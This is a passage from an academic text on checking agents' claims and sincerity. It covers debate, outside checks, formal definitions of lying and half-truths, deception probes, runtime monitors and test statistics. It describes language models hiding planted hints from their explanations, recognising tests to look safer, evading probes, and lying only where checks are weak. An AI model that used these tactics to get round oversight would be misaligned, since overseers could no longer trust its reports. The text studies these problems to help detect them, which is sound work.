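Discussion also has advantages over voting that the model leaves out. A vote works only if the agents' answers can be compared directly, which is easy for a question like "Will it flood?" but hard for one like "What should we do about the levee?". A vote also doesn't give B any reasons to examine.

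### Winning a debate and being right

Robinson and colleagues' debates on their platform, PERSUASIO, test whether the more persuasive side also wins under formal rules. Debaters argued about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and the platform assigned each one a left-wing or right-wing position. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. A debate was a draw if it had no winner after 40 turns or, when a person took part, if it ran past 30 minutes.

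Robinson and colleagues tested each of their three models in three setups. In the basic setup, the model wrote its own replies. In the second, several sub-agents listed the legal replies, drafted sentences and selected the most persuasive. The third added retrieval from a database of political arguments. These nine combinations and 13 students made 22 debaters.

Robinson and colleagues measured persuasiveness by showing crowdworkers pairs of four-turn excerpts and asking which speaker argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs. The table gives each model's rank for persuasiveness, followed by its rank under the formal rules. Both rankings come from a statistical model that estimates each debater's strength from its wins.

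| Model | Basic | Sub-agents | Sub-agents and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd, 4th | 5th, 11th | 1st, 13th |
| Grok 3 | 9th, 12th | 4th, 3rd | 2nd, 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th, 2nd | 7th, 8th | 6th, 5th |

The two debaters the crowd found most persuasive finished 13th and 14th under the formal rules. The crowd ranked the formal winner, a student, 15th. The two rankings order about 38% of all pairs of debaters differently.

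This is good evidence that the two measures differ, but the contrast between people and models is weaker than it appears in the summary. According to the text, six people placed in the formal top ten, but the published ranking lists five. All nine model setups finished in the top 14, with an average formal rank of 8, compared with about 14 for the students, so a typical model did better than a typical student. The students' results varied much more, and the best of them did very well.

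The formal ranking has several other weaknesses. A model lost only if it judged that it had conceded the point or withdrawn its opening claim, so a stubborn model could avoid losing by never doing either, and an overly polite one could lose a debate it should have won. In debates with people, GPT-4o classified the moves, so a misread sentence could end a debate. The published totals also leave fewer than five debates per student on average, so one concession could shift a student's rank considerably. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and say they cannot tell whether the differences between the rankings are larger than chance would produce. They also warn against reading much into the second-place finish of the basic Mistral model, which never debated a person.

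The choice of topic is the most serious limitation for assessing truth. No answer key exists for the trade-offs of government intervention, so neither ranking can show whether the better debater was right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) proposes the missing measure, which evaluates a debate's design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. Even in the very simple debates it analyses, a debater can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing.

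Applying that measure requires questions whose answers are known to the experimenter but not to the judge. The experimenter would also need to record the agents' answers before the debate, to count how many right answers the debate overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an encouraging result of this kind in its title. But a gain in the judge's accuracy doesn't show that debate is more accurate than a vote. Showing that would need a separate comparison.

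### Checks from outside the conversation

B can challenge A's claim just by asking questions, or it can also compare A's answers with a source that A doesn't control. The difference matters because surviving a challenge is evidence for a claim only if false claims fail that challenge more often than true ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of A's forecasts are true and 95% of the true ones survive B's challenge. The value of the challenge then depends on the proportion of false forecasts that also survive it.

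| What B can use | False forecasts that survive | Chance that a surviving forecast is true |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 95% | 70% |
| Maintenance data | 60% | 79% |
| A separate gauge | 10% | 96% |

In the first row, A answers every question fluently whether or not it is right, so B learns nothing, however long the exchange lasts. The maintenance data reveal only the errors caused by faulty gauges. The separate gauge reveals most errors because its reading depends on the river, not on what A says.

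Questions alone can reveal that A has no reason for its forecast, or that its reasons don't support its conclusion. B can check both from the messages. In mathematics this may be enough to settle whether a claim is true, because anyone can check the steps of a proof. But B cannot discover from A's messages alone that the gauge stuck at noon.

An outside check also establishes only what it tests. When Salla and colleagues used a solver to repair language models' answers, consistency improved far more than correctness. The solver is very good at checking whether answers are consistent with each other, but it has no information about whether they are true. In Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment, by contrast, the judge received facts, and the honest debater usually won.

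A second gauge is useful only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two gauges of the same make, in the same stretch of river, may both jam when silt builds up. B would then count one fault as two confirmations, just as it would if two copies of the same agent made the same mistake.

Even a good check leaves some doubt, and how much doubt B should tolerate depends on the consequences of a mistake. McBurney and Parsons distinguish the scientific question of what to believe from the regulatory question of what to do. They argue that regulators should set the acceptable rate of each kind of error case by case, according to its consequences.

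Suppose flooding the town would do 20 times as much damage as flooding the farmland. Opening the sluice floods the farmland for certain, while keeping it shut floods the town only if the river overtops. B should open the sluice whenever the chance of the river overtopping is above 1 in 20, or 5%. With the separate gauge from the table, a forecast that fails the check still has about an 11% chance of being true. B should therefore open the sluice even though A's forecast failed the challenge and is probably false.

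## Whether a challenge can reveal insincerity

When agent A's flood forecast fails a check against a second gauge, A may have made a mistake or it may have lied. Agent B can decide about the sluice tonight without knowing which, because that decision depends only on how likely a flood is. But B also has to decide how much to rely on A in future, and that depends on why the forecast was wrong. If a gauge was stuck, a technician can free it, and A's forecasts should then be as good as before. If A lied because its operator wants the farmland watered, repairing the gauge won't stop it from lying again.

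### Lies, bullshit and half-truths

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines several kinds of dishonesty by what the speaker says, believes and intends. Here, Tell(*p*) means that A tells B that *p*, Int(A, *p*) means that A intends that *p*, and Bel(A, *p*), as before, means that A believes *p*.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sincere statement | Tell(*p*) ∧ Bel(A, *p*) |
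| Lie | Tell(*p*) ∧ Bel(A, ¬*p*) ∧ Int(A, Bel(B, *p*)) |
| Bullshit | Tell(*p*) ∧ ¬Bel(A, *p*) ∧ ¬Bel(A, ¬*p*) |
| Withholding | ¬Tell(*p*) ∧ Bel(A, *p*) ∧ Int(A, ¬Bel(B, *p*)) |

Agent A lies if it forecasts a flood that it believes will not happen and wants B to expect one. It bullshits if it forecasts a flood with no view on whether one will happen, perhaps because its gauge has been offline all day but the network pays its operator for every forecast. It withholds information if it believes the gauge is stuck, does not tell B, and wants B not to believe this.

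A can also mislead B without saying anything it believes is false, by telling what Sakama and colleagues call a half-truth. The speaker makes a sincere statement, expecting the hearer to draw a conclusion from it that the speaker believes is false, and doesn't correct it. In their example, John tells his girlfriend Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping she will infer that he has a stable income and agree to marry him, but doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt.

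Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, calls the same tactic deception and says it works because B draws conclusions that usually hold, such as that a bird can fly. If A mentions a bird but not that it is a penguin, B can wrongly conclude that it flies. If B drew only conclusions that its information guaranteed, an omission could deprive it of a true conclusion but never give it a false one. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, took up the same three categories for languages used to program agents.

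### True lies and honest falsehoods

The table's definition of a lie does not require the statement to be false, but philosophers disagree about whether it should. As Frankfurt noted in *On Bullshit* (1988), some accounts count a statement as a lie only if it is false, while others require only that the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive. The dispute continues, although Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, reports wide agreement that a liar must at least disbelieve what it asserts.

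Caminada starts from knowledge instead of belief. In his simplest definitions, a speaker lies if it asserts *p* while knowing that *p* is false, and bullshits if it asserts *p* without knowing whether *p* is true or false. Nobody can know something false, so a lie in this sense is always false. The two sets of definitions classify A's flood forecast differently, even if we grant that good evidence about the coming night can amount to knowledge:

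| What A believes | What happens | Belief-based verdict | Knowledge-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, from a stuck gauge | No flood | Sincere | Bullshit |
| No flood, from good evidence | No flood | Lie | Lie |
| No flood, but a storm arrives | Flood | Lie | Bullshit |
| Nothing either way | Either | Bullshit | Bullshit |

The belief-based definitions are better for judging sincerity. The knowledge-based definitions put an honest agent with a stuck gauge in the same class as one that never looked at its gauge, and they do not count an agent as lying if it believed its claim was false but the weather happened to make it true.

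Both treat belief or knowledge as all or nothing. Marsili asks how confident a speaker must be that a statement is false before it counts as a lie. Suppose agent A thinks a flood is 40% likely and announces that the river will overtop. A does not believe this, but is hardly convinced that it is false. The case is clearer if the protocol requires forecasts to include a probability, because A is plainly insincere if it announces 90% when its estimate is 40%.

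### Why bullshit is the easiest to expose

Caminada also proposes a looser notion of knowledge for matters where nobody can look up the truth: an agent knows *p* if it has an argument for *p* that it can defend against criticism. He imagines that Alex and Bob both think a bank is about to fail because of its investments in mortgages. Bob has also heard the finance minister promise to rescue the bank, and knows that the state can't afford to. Charles has heard only about the mortgages and the promise. If Charles objects that the state will step in, only Bob can answer him. Alex's claim is therefore closer to bullshit than Bob's, although both say the same thing.

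A challenge directly tests how well a speaker can defend a claim, since it asks for an argument and then raises objections. An agent that issued a forecast without looking at any data will struggle to explain it, unless it also invents the data. But a well-defended claim can still be false. Caminada accepts that Charles counts as more knowledgeable than Alex, even though Charles has reached the wrong conclusion and Alex the right one.

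Lies are harder to expose by challenging them, because a liar may know the subject well. An agent that has studied a river for years can give a strong argument for a flood it does not expect.

### The simulation argument

McBurney and Parsons argued in 2002 that a sufficiently clever agent can always simulate whatever mental state the rules of a language require. If they are right, questioning cannot reliably distinguish sincere agents from insincere ones.

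The argument becomes precise if we treat questioning as a test. Suppose B has a fixed method for choosing its questions, which may take A's earlier answers into account. Let P_S(*T*) be the probability that a sincere agent produces the transcript *T* under this method, and let P_I(*T*) be the probability that an insincere agent does. B's test is a rule that flags each transcript with some probability φ(*T*). It then flags the two kinds of agent at these rates:

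Sincere agents: Σ φ(*T*) P_S(*T*)

Insincere agents: Σ φ(*T*) P_I(*T*)

If sincere and insincere agents produce every transcript with the same probability (P_S = P_I), a test that catches 90% of insincere agents will also accuse 90% of sincere ones, no matter how clever the test is or how much computing power B has to run it.

Even an imperfect imitation of sincerity limits how well B can detect insincere agents. The rate at which B accuses insincere agents can exceed the rate at which it accuses sincere ones by at most ½ Σ |P_S(*T*) − P_I(*T*)|, the total variation distance between the two distributions. If this distance is 0.05 and B accuses 1% of sincere agents, it can catch at most 6% of insincere ones.

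This is a theorem, so B can detect insincerity only if its premise is false. McBurney and Parsons's "always" is too strong, because the premise has to hold for everything B can observe, and B may know things about the river that are not in the transcript. When a sincere A forecasts a flood, it has usually rained heavily in the hills. When A invents a flood, it may not have. B may therefore be able to tell the two cases apart by checking the rain records, even if A's words are the same in both. To imitate a sincere agent fully, A would have to forecast floods on the same nights as a sincere agent, and then it could not use false forecasts to get the farmland watered.

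If believing something means basing one's reasoning and actions on it, and A acts on its forecast in everything it does, including operating its own gates when nobody is watching, then A believes the forecast rather than simulating the belief. A is pretending only if some part of its behaviour depends on what it really expects. The argument is therefore strongest when B sees only A's messages.

### What each "why?" requires of a liar

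Suppose that one night A's gauge is working and shows the river well below the danger mark. A expects the bank to hold but tells B at six o'clock that there will be a flood. B keeps asking for reasons, and A invents them.

| B's question | A's answer | New claims that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Why will the river overtop? | The bridge gauge is above the danger mark, and that always means a flood. | The gauge's present reading, and what followed earlier high readings |
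| Why do you say the gauge is high? | It read 4.2 metres at five o'clock. | The five o'clock entry in the gauge's log, and the level at the next gauge downstream |
| Why has the river risen so fast? | Heavy rain began in the hills at two. | Rain records, and the flow into the reservoir upstream |
| Why didn't you report the rain? | My transmitter was down from two until four. | Whether anyone received a message from A during those hours |

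B's log contains a routine message that A sent at half past three, so B can tell that A's last answer is false without knowing anything about the river. B could not have checked the original forecast against the log.

The last two questions are about things A has not mentioned. A protocol that lets B demand support only for claims A has already made would allow the first two questions but not these. A designer who wants agents to detect lies should give them more freedom than they need just to examine an argument.

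Each detail A invents gives B another chance to expose the lie. If every detail carries an independent 20% risk of exposure, a liar escapes detection 41% of the time after four details and only 11% of the time after ten. These figures probably overstate B's chances, because A will choose details that it expects nobody to check.

A's best policy is therefore to invent as little as possible. Sakama and colleagues recommend this as a maxim for dishonest agents, partly because a bigger lie moves the hearer's beliefs further from reality, which increases the risk of detection. But if the protocol obliges speakers to justify their claims, B can treat a refusal to elaborate as a lack of support.

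A half-truth is a safer option for A. Suppose that on another night the gauge has stuck at a high reading and A has received the fault report. A tells B that the display reads 4.2 metres and that the river usually floods at that level. Both statements are true, and asking "why?" will only produce more true statements about the display. B needs a different question, such as "Do you know of anything that counts against a flood?" A must then mention the fault, refuse to answer, or lie. If A answers "no", B still can't tell that the answer is false, but anyone who later finds the fault report in A's records can. If B had not asked, they would find only that A had left out the fault, and A could claim not to have thought it worth mentioning.

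Sakama and colleagues rank half-truths as the least bad form of dishonesty, ahead of withholding information, bullshit and lies. If agents followed this ranking, B could catch A in a half-truth and still trust A not to lie. The ranking makes sense as a guide to how far A departs from sincere speech, but it is less useful to B, because a half-truth can lead to the same flooded farmland as a lie and contains no false statement for B to find.

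### Where the imitation can break down

A human liar has to remember both the true story and the false one, but software can easily store both and may not need to invent a story. A's operator could run an honest forecasting program and feed it a false gauge reading. The program would reason from that reading as it would from a real one, so its answers would be as fluent and consistent as an honest agent's. If the program had no other information about the river, it would be sincere, and only the operator would be lying.

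Limits on memory and computation therefore protect B less than one might expect, but the trick becomes harder as B asks about more things. If B asks about rainfall, water temperature and the flow at the dam, the operator must supply consistent false values for all three. With enough questions, the operator would have to simulate a whole river and make the simulation agree with instruments that other agents can read.

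B can also ask questions it already knows the answers to. Caminada suggests this for clients who cannot judge a consultant's expertise in general but know one small part of the subject well. For example, someone from a small country can judge an international politics magazine by reading what it writes about that country.

Suppose B knows the answers to 10% of the questions it asks, A cannot tell which ones, and A lies in reply to seven of them. The chance that B catches at least one lie is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If A can tell which answers B knows, it can lie only about the others, and the chance is zero. Caminada expects consultants to adapt by learning what their clients are likely to know. He noticed that one magazine had presented "may you live in interesting times" as a Chinese saying. He knew that no such saying exists in China, but few of the magazine's mostly Western readers would,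 so the magazine was unlikely to lose subscribers over the mistake. B should therefore keep its sources private and vary its questions.

Test questions also need to cover subjects on which A has a reason to lie. An agent whose only goal is to get one sluice opened can answer every question about pumps and levees truthfully.

Questioning several agents separately is an old way to detect insincerity. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her with a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was, and they name different ones. B could do the same if A and another monitor, C, both claim to have read the gauge at five o'clock. If each invents a reading from ten equally plausible values, they will agree one time in ten. If they invent three unrelated details of this kind, they will agree on all three one time in a thousand.

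The method fails if A and C prepared their answers together. It can also fail without any contact between them, because two copies of one program may invent the same details from the same inputs. Honest agents can disagree, for instance because their clocks differ, so B has to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

If B deals with A repeatedly, it can keep a record of how often A is right. Suppose 90% of A's honest forecasts come true but only 20% of its lies do. If a fifth of its forecasts are lies, its overall accuracy falls to 76%. Over 100 forecasts, an honest A would usually get between 84 and 96 right, so B would probably notice. But an agent that stays honest for 99 nights and lies on the one that matters most will have almost the same record as an honest agent, so its past accuracy will be little help in detecting that lie.

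### Lies and honest mistakes

Most of these checks reveal that something A said is false, which does not mean that A lied. A sincere agent with a stuck gauge would also contradict the rain records and disagree with an agent that read another gauge.

Suppose agents make 100 flood forecasts. Eighty come from honest agents with working gauges, ten come from honest agents with stuck gauges, and ten are lies. Records show heavy rain in the hills before 90% of the forecasts based on working gauges, but before only 30% of the other 20.

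| Source of the forecast | Number | Number without heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent, working gauge | 80 | 8 |
| Honest agent, stuck gauge | 10 | 7 |
| Lie | 10 | 7 |

When the rain doesn't come, the chance that the forecast was a lie rises from 10% to 7 in 22, or about 32%. The chance that it was an honest mistake rises by the same amount. If B treated all 22 failed forecasts as lies, it would be wrong about 15 of them.

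To tell lies from mistakes, B has to compare A's statements with the data A had. If A honestly reported 4.2 metres from a stuck gauge, the gauge's log will show that figure. If A invented it, the log will show something else. A second gauge is better than the log for checking whether a flood is coming, but it cannot separate a lie from a mistake because the river is low in both cases.

Even with the log, B cannot be sure what A believed. A transmission fault may have changed 2.4 metres to 4.2 before the reading reached A. In the half-truth example, A's words match the log, so B would also need to know whether A had received the fault report. Even if A had received it, the part of A that makes forecasts may never have used it. B can use each record to rule out some innocent explanations, but must still judge how plausible the remaining ones are.

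The pattern of A's errors can help B judge whether A is insincere. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten false forecasts would all favour A's operator would be about one in a thousand. But a gauge stuck at a high reading also produces errors in one direction. False alarms that came only in weeks when the farmland was dry would be stronger evidence of insincerity, because a stuck gauge would cause false alarms regardless of what the operator wanted. B learns less from A's reaction to the fault report, because a liar can retract the forecast as easily as an honest agent can.

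### What a language model believes

These comparisons assume that A has beliefs and may assert something different. An engineer can at least inspect the beliefs of an agent that stores them explicitly. A language model has no such store and computes its output from fixed numerical parameters and temporary internal values called activations, so anyone who wants to know what it believes has to decide what to count as a belief.

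One way to identify what a model believes is to look at what it says consistently when nobody has given it a reason to say otherwise. Another is to look at what it does, such as which sluice it opens. A third is to look for activations that differ according to whether a statement is true and that affect the model's later output. These methods can give different answers for the same model.

In the e-reader conversation in *MultiChallenge*, most models dropped a correct instruction in order to agree with the user. It is hard to tell whether such a model still believed the instruction and agreed insincerely, or had no settled belief about it. Asking the same question many times, with different wording and different hints about what the user thinks, would help to decide. If the answer stays the same until the user expresses an opinion, that is some evidence that the model has a belief and sets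 it aside. If the answer also changes with trivial rewording, bullshit is a better description than lying.

The logic that Sakama and colleagues use also fits language models poorly. It assumes that agents always know what they do and do not believe, so nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs, because that would require having no view on whether one believes something. But when a language model explains why it expects a flood, it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not draw on whatever produced the forecast. The model may therefore bullshit about its own reasons, which the logic rules out.

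### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An experimenter can test a model's explanation by changing only one part of its input. Suppose A is built on a language model. The experimenter gives it the same river data twice, once with a note that the operator's farmland needs water and once without. If A forecasts a flood only when the note is there but explains its forecast entirely by the gauge, its explanation leaves out something that affected the forecast.

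If the note changed the forecast in 30 of 100 such pairs and A mentioned it in 6 of those 30 explanations, A would have disclosed the influence 20% of the time. This rate should exclude the other 70 pairs, because in those A had no influence to disclose. Language models sometimes fail tests of this kind by using a planted hint to choose an answer and then omitting the hint from their explanation.

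Failing the test does not show that the model meant to mislead anyone, since it may have no access to what caused its answer. If the model passes, the result is evidence only about the influence the experimenter chose to test. The same limits apply when someone else reads the reasoning a model wrote out before answering.

B can still judge A's explanation as an argument, whatever made A give it. The explanation becomes misleading only if B treats it as a full account of A's motives, and so concludes that farmland, which it doesn't mention, played no part.

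### Looking for lies inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's activations rather than its answers. They record the activations while the model gives answers they have labelled as honest or dishonest, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They then apply the probe to new answers.

The probe's training labels are a weak point. To collect examples of lying, researchers may instruct a model to lie, and the probe may learn to recognise the instruction and miss lies that the model tells for other reasons. It may also learn to recognise false sentences rather than lies. Such a probe could flag fiction or a quotation of someone else's mistake, and would miss a half-truth, in which the model says nothing that it represents internally as false. A fair test therefore needs kinds of deception absent from the training examples, as well as honest answers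 that happen to be false.

If lies are much rarer than honest statements, most of a probe's flags may be false alarms, as with the detectors of contradictions in conversations, but the flags could still help an engineer decide which statements to investigate. A model may also be able to evade this kind of monitoring.

In 2009, McBurney and Parsons suggested that verifying an agent's internal states might be conceptually impossible, again because a clever agent could simulate them. But engineers can change an activation that seems to represent "the river will overtop" and see whether the model's forecasts and its handling of the sluice change with it. If only the forecasts change, the activation controls what the model says about the river but not what it does about it. B can't run this experiment unless A's operator gives it access to the model.

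## Run-time challenge and design-time testing compared

People often use the word "verification" for four different activities, some done before deployment and others at run time. A designer can prove that the rules of a dialogue have some property, for example that every dialogue ends. Before deployment, engineers can prove that a particular agent behaves well or test whether it does. While agents talk, a monitor can compare their messages with the rules, and one agent can challenge another's claim.

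### What each activity needs to know

In 2002 Frank Guerin and Jeremy Pitt classified the first three activities by the information available and by when they take place. Alberti describes their scheme in *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*. Chesani (2007) adds in *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols* that observers can also check later, from logs.

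| What someone verifies | Information needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| An agent will always comply with the rules | The agent's program | Design time |
| An agent has complied so far | The agent's observable behaviour | Run time, or later from logs |
| The protocol has a certain property | The rules alone | Design time |

Wooldridge's proof that a program respects the meaning of its messages belongs in the first row. The scheme has no row for challenges because it covers whether agents obey rules and what follows if they do. An agent that obeys every rule can still make a false claim, as A does if it forecasts a flood that doesn't happen.

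A proof about the protocol needs no access to the agents' code, but it holds only for agents that follow the protocol. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, point out that agents built by different parties may fail to follow the rules, or choose not to. Someone therefore still has to monitor the agents' behaviour at run time.

Design-time and run-time checking can also overlap. Osman (2008), in *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions*, considers open systems in which agents keep meeting new kinds of interaction, and argues that each agent should decide for itself whether an interaction with a particular group is suitable. B could then check an unfamiliar protocol just before joining, when it also knows who the other participants are.

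### Searching a dialogue protocol for faults

Magrhaby (2013), in *Bridging the Specification Protocol Gap in Argumentation*, checks dialogue protocols, including one for persuasion, by searching the states they can reach. The designer first draws a diagram of the locutions that may open a dialogue, reply to one another and end it. Software turns the diagram into a protocol that agents can run, and then into a coloured Petri net. A Petri net models a process as a set of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. In a coloured net the tokens also carry data, such as the content of a message. A standard tool works out which states the net can reach, and a program compares them with the diagram. It checks that:

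- the dialogue opens with a permitted locution;
- it ends with a permitted locution and leaves the commitment store as it should be;
- the turn passes to the other agent after each message;
- each message is a permitted reply to the one before;
- the dialogue continues after any locution that is not meant to end it.

A search of this kind could find the endless challenges that the 2000 protocol of Amgoud and colleagues allows. Suppose A's only argument for its flood forecast *f* is *f* itself. If each state consists of the last message and the contents of the stores, one possible dialogue goes like this:

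| State | Last message | A's store | A possible next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asserts *f* | *f* | 2 |
| 2 | B challenges *f* | *f* | 3 |
| 3 | A asserts {*f*} in support | *f* | 2 |

B's second challenge leads back to state 2, so the program has found an endless dialogue after exploring three states.

The designer could break the loop by restoring DC's record of challenges and its ban on question-begging, but each state must then include the record. If B might challenge any of 30 claims, there are 2³⁰ possible records, more than a billion. Magrhaby warns that the search can run out of memory, and that even two agents can produce infinitely many states if they get into a loop.

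A protocol can also pass all the checks and still be bad, because the software only compares it with the designer's diagram. For example, if the diagram contained Fatio's rule against answering a question with a retraction, the software would not flag it. The search performs verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) but not validation (checking whether the specification meets the need), a distinction Winikoff (2010) draws in *Assurance of Agent Systems*.

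### Watching the messages

*Intentional dialogues in multi-agent systems based on ontologies and argumentation* (Engelmann, 2022) describes a monitor called RV4JaCa and tries it out in a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. One component observes every message between the agents. Another converts each message into a standard format that records its sender, receiver, type and content, then passes it to a separate program, which checks it against a formal property. If the message violates the property, RV4JaCa can add a belief to a monitoring agent, which then warns the agents concerned.

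Alberti's system turns the rules of a dialogue into expectations about what will happen next. For example, when B asks A for its reasons, the system could create an expectation that A will reply within five minutes. The expectation stays pending until A replies, which fulfils it, or the time runs out, which violates it. In *SOCS-SI*, Alberti, Chesani and colleagues (2005) built this into a tool that collects events from several sources into one history and checks it against the specification.

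The deadline is essential. If the rule required only that A reply eventually, no one could ever show that A had broken it, because A could still reply later.

A monitor can also check commitments about actions. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* expresses these commitments in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events, and tests agents' behaviour against them. This requires no knowledge of how the agents work inside. If agent A has promised agent B hourly readings, the monitor can report the first missing reading.

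However, monitors can miss problems or detect them too late. If A and the agent responsible for road closures also talk over a private channel, a monitor on the main network won't detect those messages. RV4JaCa also issues its warning after the message is sent, so B may already have opened the sluice. And a monitor doesn't ask for reasons, so if no agent asks A for its reasons, A can have none and still show no violations.

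### What the methods can establish

Each entry in the table gives the most that a method can normally establish, followed by the main assumption behind it.

| | Proving the protocol | Proving or testing the agent | Monitoring | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Agents can follow the rules without getting stuck, if the model of the protocol is right | A proof shows that A always obeys, if the model matches reality; tests show that A seldom disobeys, if they resemble deployment | Which messages broke the rules, if the monitor sees them all | Whether A answers as it must, if the rules oblige it to |
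| Consistency | No legal dialogue leaves a contradictory store, if the agents obey the rules | A never or seldom contradicts itself, on the same assumptions | Contradictions in A's record, if the software interprets its claims correctly | Contradictions between A's claims and its reasons, if A states its reasons |
| Support | Agents can always ask for reasons, if the others keep to the rules | A has an argument for what it asserts, if engineers can inspect its data | Whether A replied with an argument, if the software can recognise one | Whether A's argument withstands B's objections, if B can evaluate it |
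| Truth | Nothing about the river | How often A's claims are true, if engineers know the right answers and conditions stay the same | Which claims conflict with other data, if those data are accurate | Which claims B can refute, if B's evidence is sound |
| Sincerity | Nothing about what A believes | A asserts only what it believes, if its beliefs are identifiable and guide its actions | Mismatches between A's words and actions, if the monitor can see both | Signs of lying, if liars answer differently from sincere agents |

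Access to an agent's program helps most in checking whether the agent is sincere, especially if it stores its beliefs explicitly, as in Wooldridge and colleagues' language MABLE. Challenging the agent is most useful for checking whether it has support for its claims.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the flood authority tests A on 300 past nights, chosen at random, and A makes one claim about each. The authority knows what the river did, and none of A's claims is false. If A's real rate of false claims is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that is

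0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent with a rate above 1% would therefore pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians express this as an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that A's rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how good such agents usually are.

If A makes 100,000 claims after deployment, a false-claim rate of 1% still allows about 1,000 false ones. The upper limit on that rate after *n* clean tests is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to one false claim in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

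The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the authority used only 30 nights and described each in ten different ways, A might get all ten versions of a night right or all ten wrong. The 300 results would then contain only as much information as 30 tests, and the limit would be about 9.5%.

The tests must also resemble the conditions A will meet. If the gauge worked on all 300 nights, A's success is very weak evidence of what it will do when the gauge sticks. And engineers must not have adjusted A until it passed these particular tests, because a clean result would then be expected.

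### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better in tests because it recognises them. Recognising a test doesn't require much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. A could detect a test that uses past data by comparing the dates in the data with its own clock.

Language models can detect subtler clues, such as an oddly artificial scenario, and their written reasoning sometimes includes the remark that they are probably being tested. They may not behave differently as a result, but if a model does behave better when it detects signs of a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

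Suppose A recognises 80% of its tests as tests and makes no false claims in those. In the other 20%, it makes false claims as often as it will in deployment. Its overall rate in the tests is a fifth of its rate in deployment, so an upper limit of 1% in the tests becomes 5% in deployment, or up to 5,000 false claims in 100,000. If A recognised every test, even a million tests without a false claim would set no upper limit on its rate in deployment.

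The authority is unlikely to know the figure of 80%. It could count the tests in which A mentions its suspicions, but A might recognise others without saying so. It could also run each test twice, once with an obvious sign that it is a test and once without, and see whether A's claims change. If they do, recognition affects A's behaviour, but if they stay the same, A may have recognised both versions.

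Run-time challenge has an advantage over design-time testing because B challenges a forecast only after A has made it. A can then only defend the forecast, retract it or refuse to answer. In a test, by contrast, A can recognise that it is being tested before it makes a claim. B loses this advantage if A can predict which claims B will challenge.

### What occasional challenges catch

Suppose B challenges 5% of A's claims at random, and a challenge exposes a false claim 60% of the time. The chance that B catches any particular false claim is

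0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

At 3%, nearly all false claims get through. But B is fairly likely to catch an agent that makes many of them. If A makes 50 false claims, the chance that B exposes at least one is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

On average, B would expose only one or two of the 50. Occasional challenges can therefore show that A makes false claims, but they do little to protect B from any particular one. They are also a weak deterrent on their own, because by the earlier formula, a 3% chance of exposure deters lying only if the penalty is more than 32 times the gain from a lie.

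The figure of 78% assumes that each false claim has the same, independent chance of exposure. In reality, all 50 might come from one stuck gauge. Suppose there is a 60% chance that B has the data to expose this fault whenever it challenges one of the claims, and a 40% chance that it can never expose it. B then catches at least one of the 50 with probability

0.6 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 0.55

However many false claims the gauge produces, this can't rise above 60%.

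An agent that adapts can make the calculation even less reliable. If A learns which subjects B knows little about and lies only about those, a challenge might expose only 10% of the lies. B's chance of catching at least one of 50 would fall to about 22%. If A can predict which claims B will challenge, the chance falls to zero, so B should pick at least some of the claims it challenges at random and keep the choice secret until A has spoken.

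B must also allow for mistakes. If 1% of A's 100,000 claims are false, B's challenges will expose about 30 of the false claims, but B will also challenge about 4,950 true ones. If A fails to defend 2% of these true claims, perhaps because it has lost a record, B will have about 99 false alarms.

### What a challenge costs

Challenging a claim takes time, so B should do it before acting only if the answer could change what it does. In the earlier example, B should open the sluice even if A's forecast fails the check against a separate gauge, so waiting cannot improve tonight's decision. B should act at once and challenge A afterwards, to find out how far to rely on it next time.

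Waiting can make sense if the check is more accurate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 forecasts are true, and a new check wrongly rejects 1% of the true ones and catches 90% of the false ones. It rejects 277 forecasts, 7 of them true. If B keeps the sluice shut in those cases, it saves the farmland 277 times and floods the town 7 times. Flooding the town does 20 times as much damage, so the net saving is 277 − 140 = 137 farmland floods. But if the wait makes B open the sluice too late in 1% of the 693 cases in which a true forecast passes, the town floods about seven more times, which cancels the saving.

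Challenges also use computing time. B can send "why?" with almost no effort, while A may have to search its whole knowledge base for an argument. If nine monitors receive the same claims from A and each challenges a random 5%, about 37% of the claims will receive at least one challenge. If the monitors share what they find, they have at least a 22% chance of exposing any given false claim, compared with 3% for B alone. A then receives nine times as many challenges, though it could publish its answers so that it needs to give each one only once.

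A's reasons may include private information. To support its forecast, A might have to reveal when a power company plans to release water from its dam, which could help the company's competitors. The authority could appoint an inspector to examine such reasons in confidence and tell B only whether they are sound. This protects the company, but B can no longer compare the reasons with its own maintenance data. Monitoring raises the same problem on a larger scale, because whoever runs the monitor can read every message it checks.

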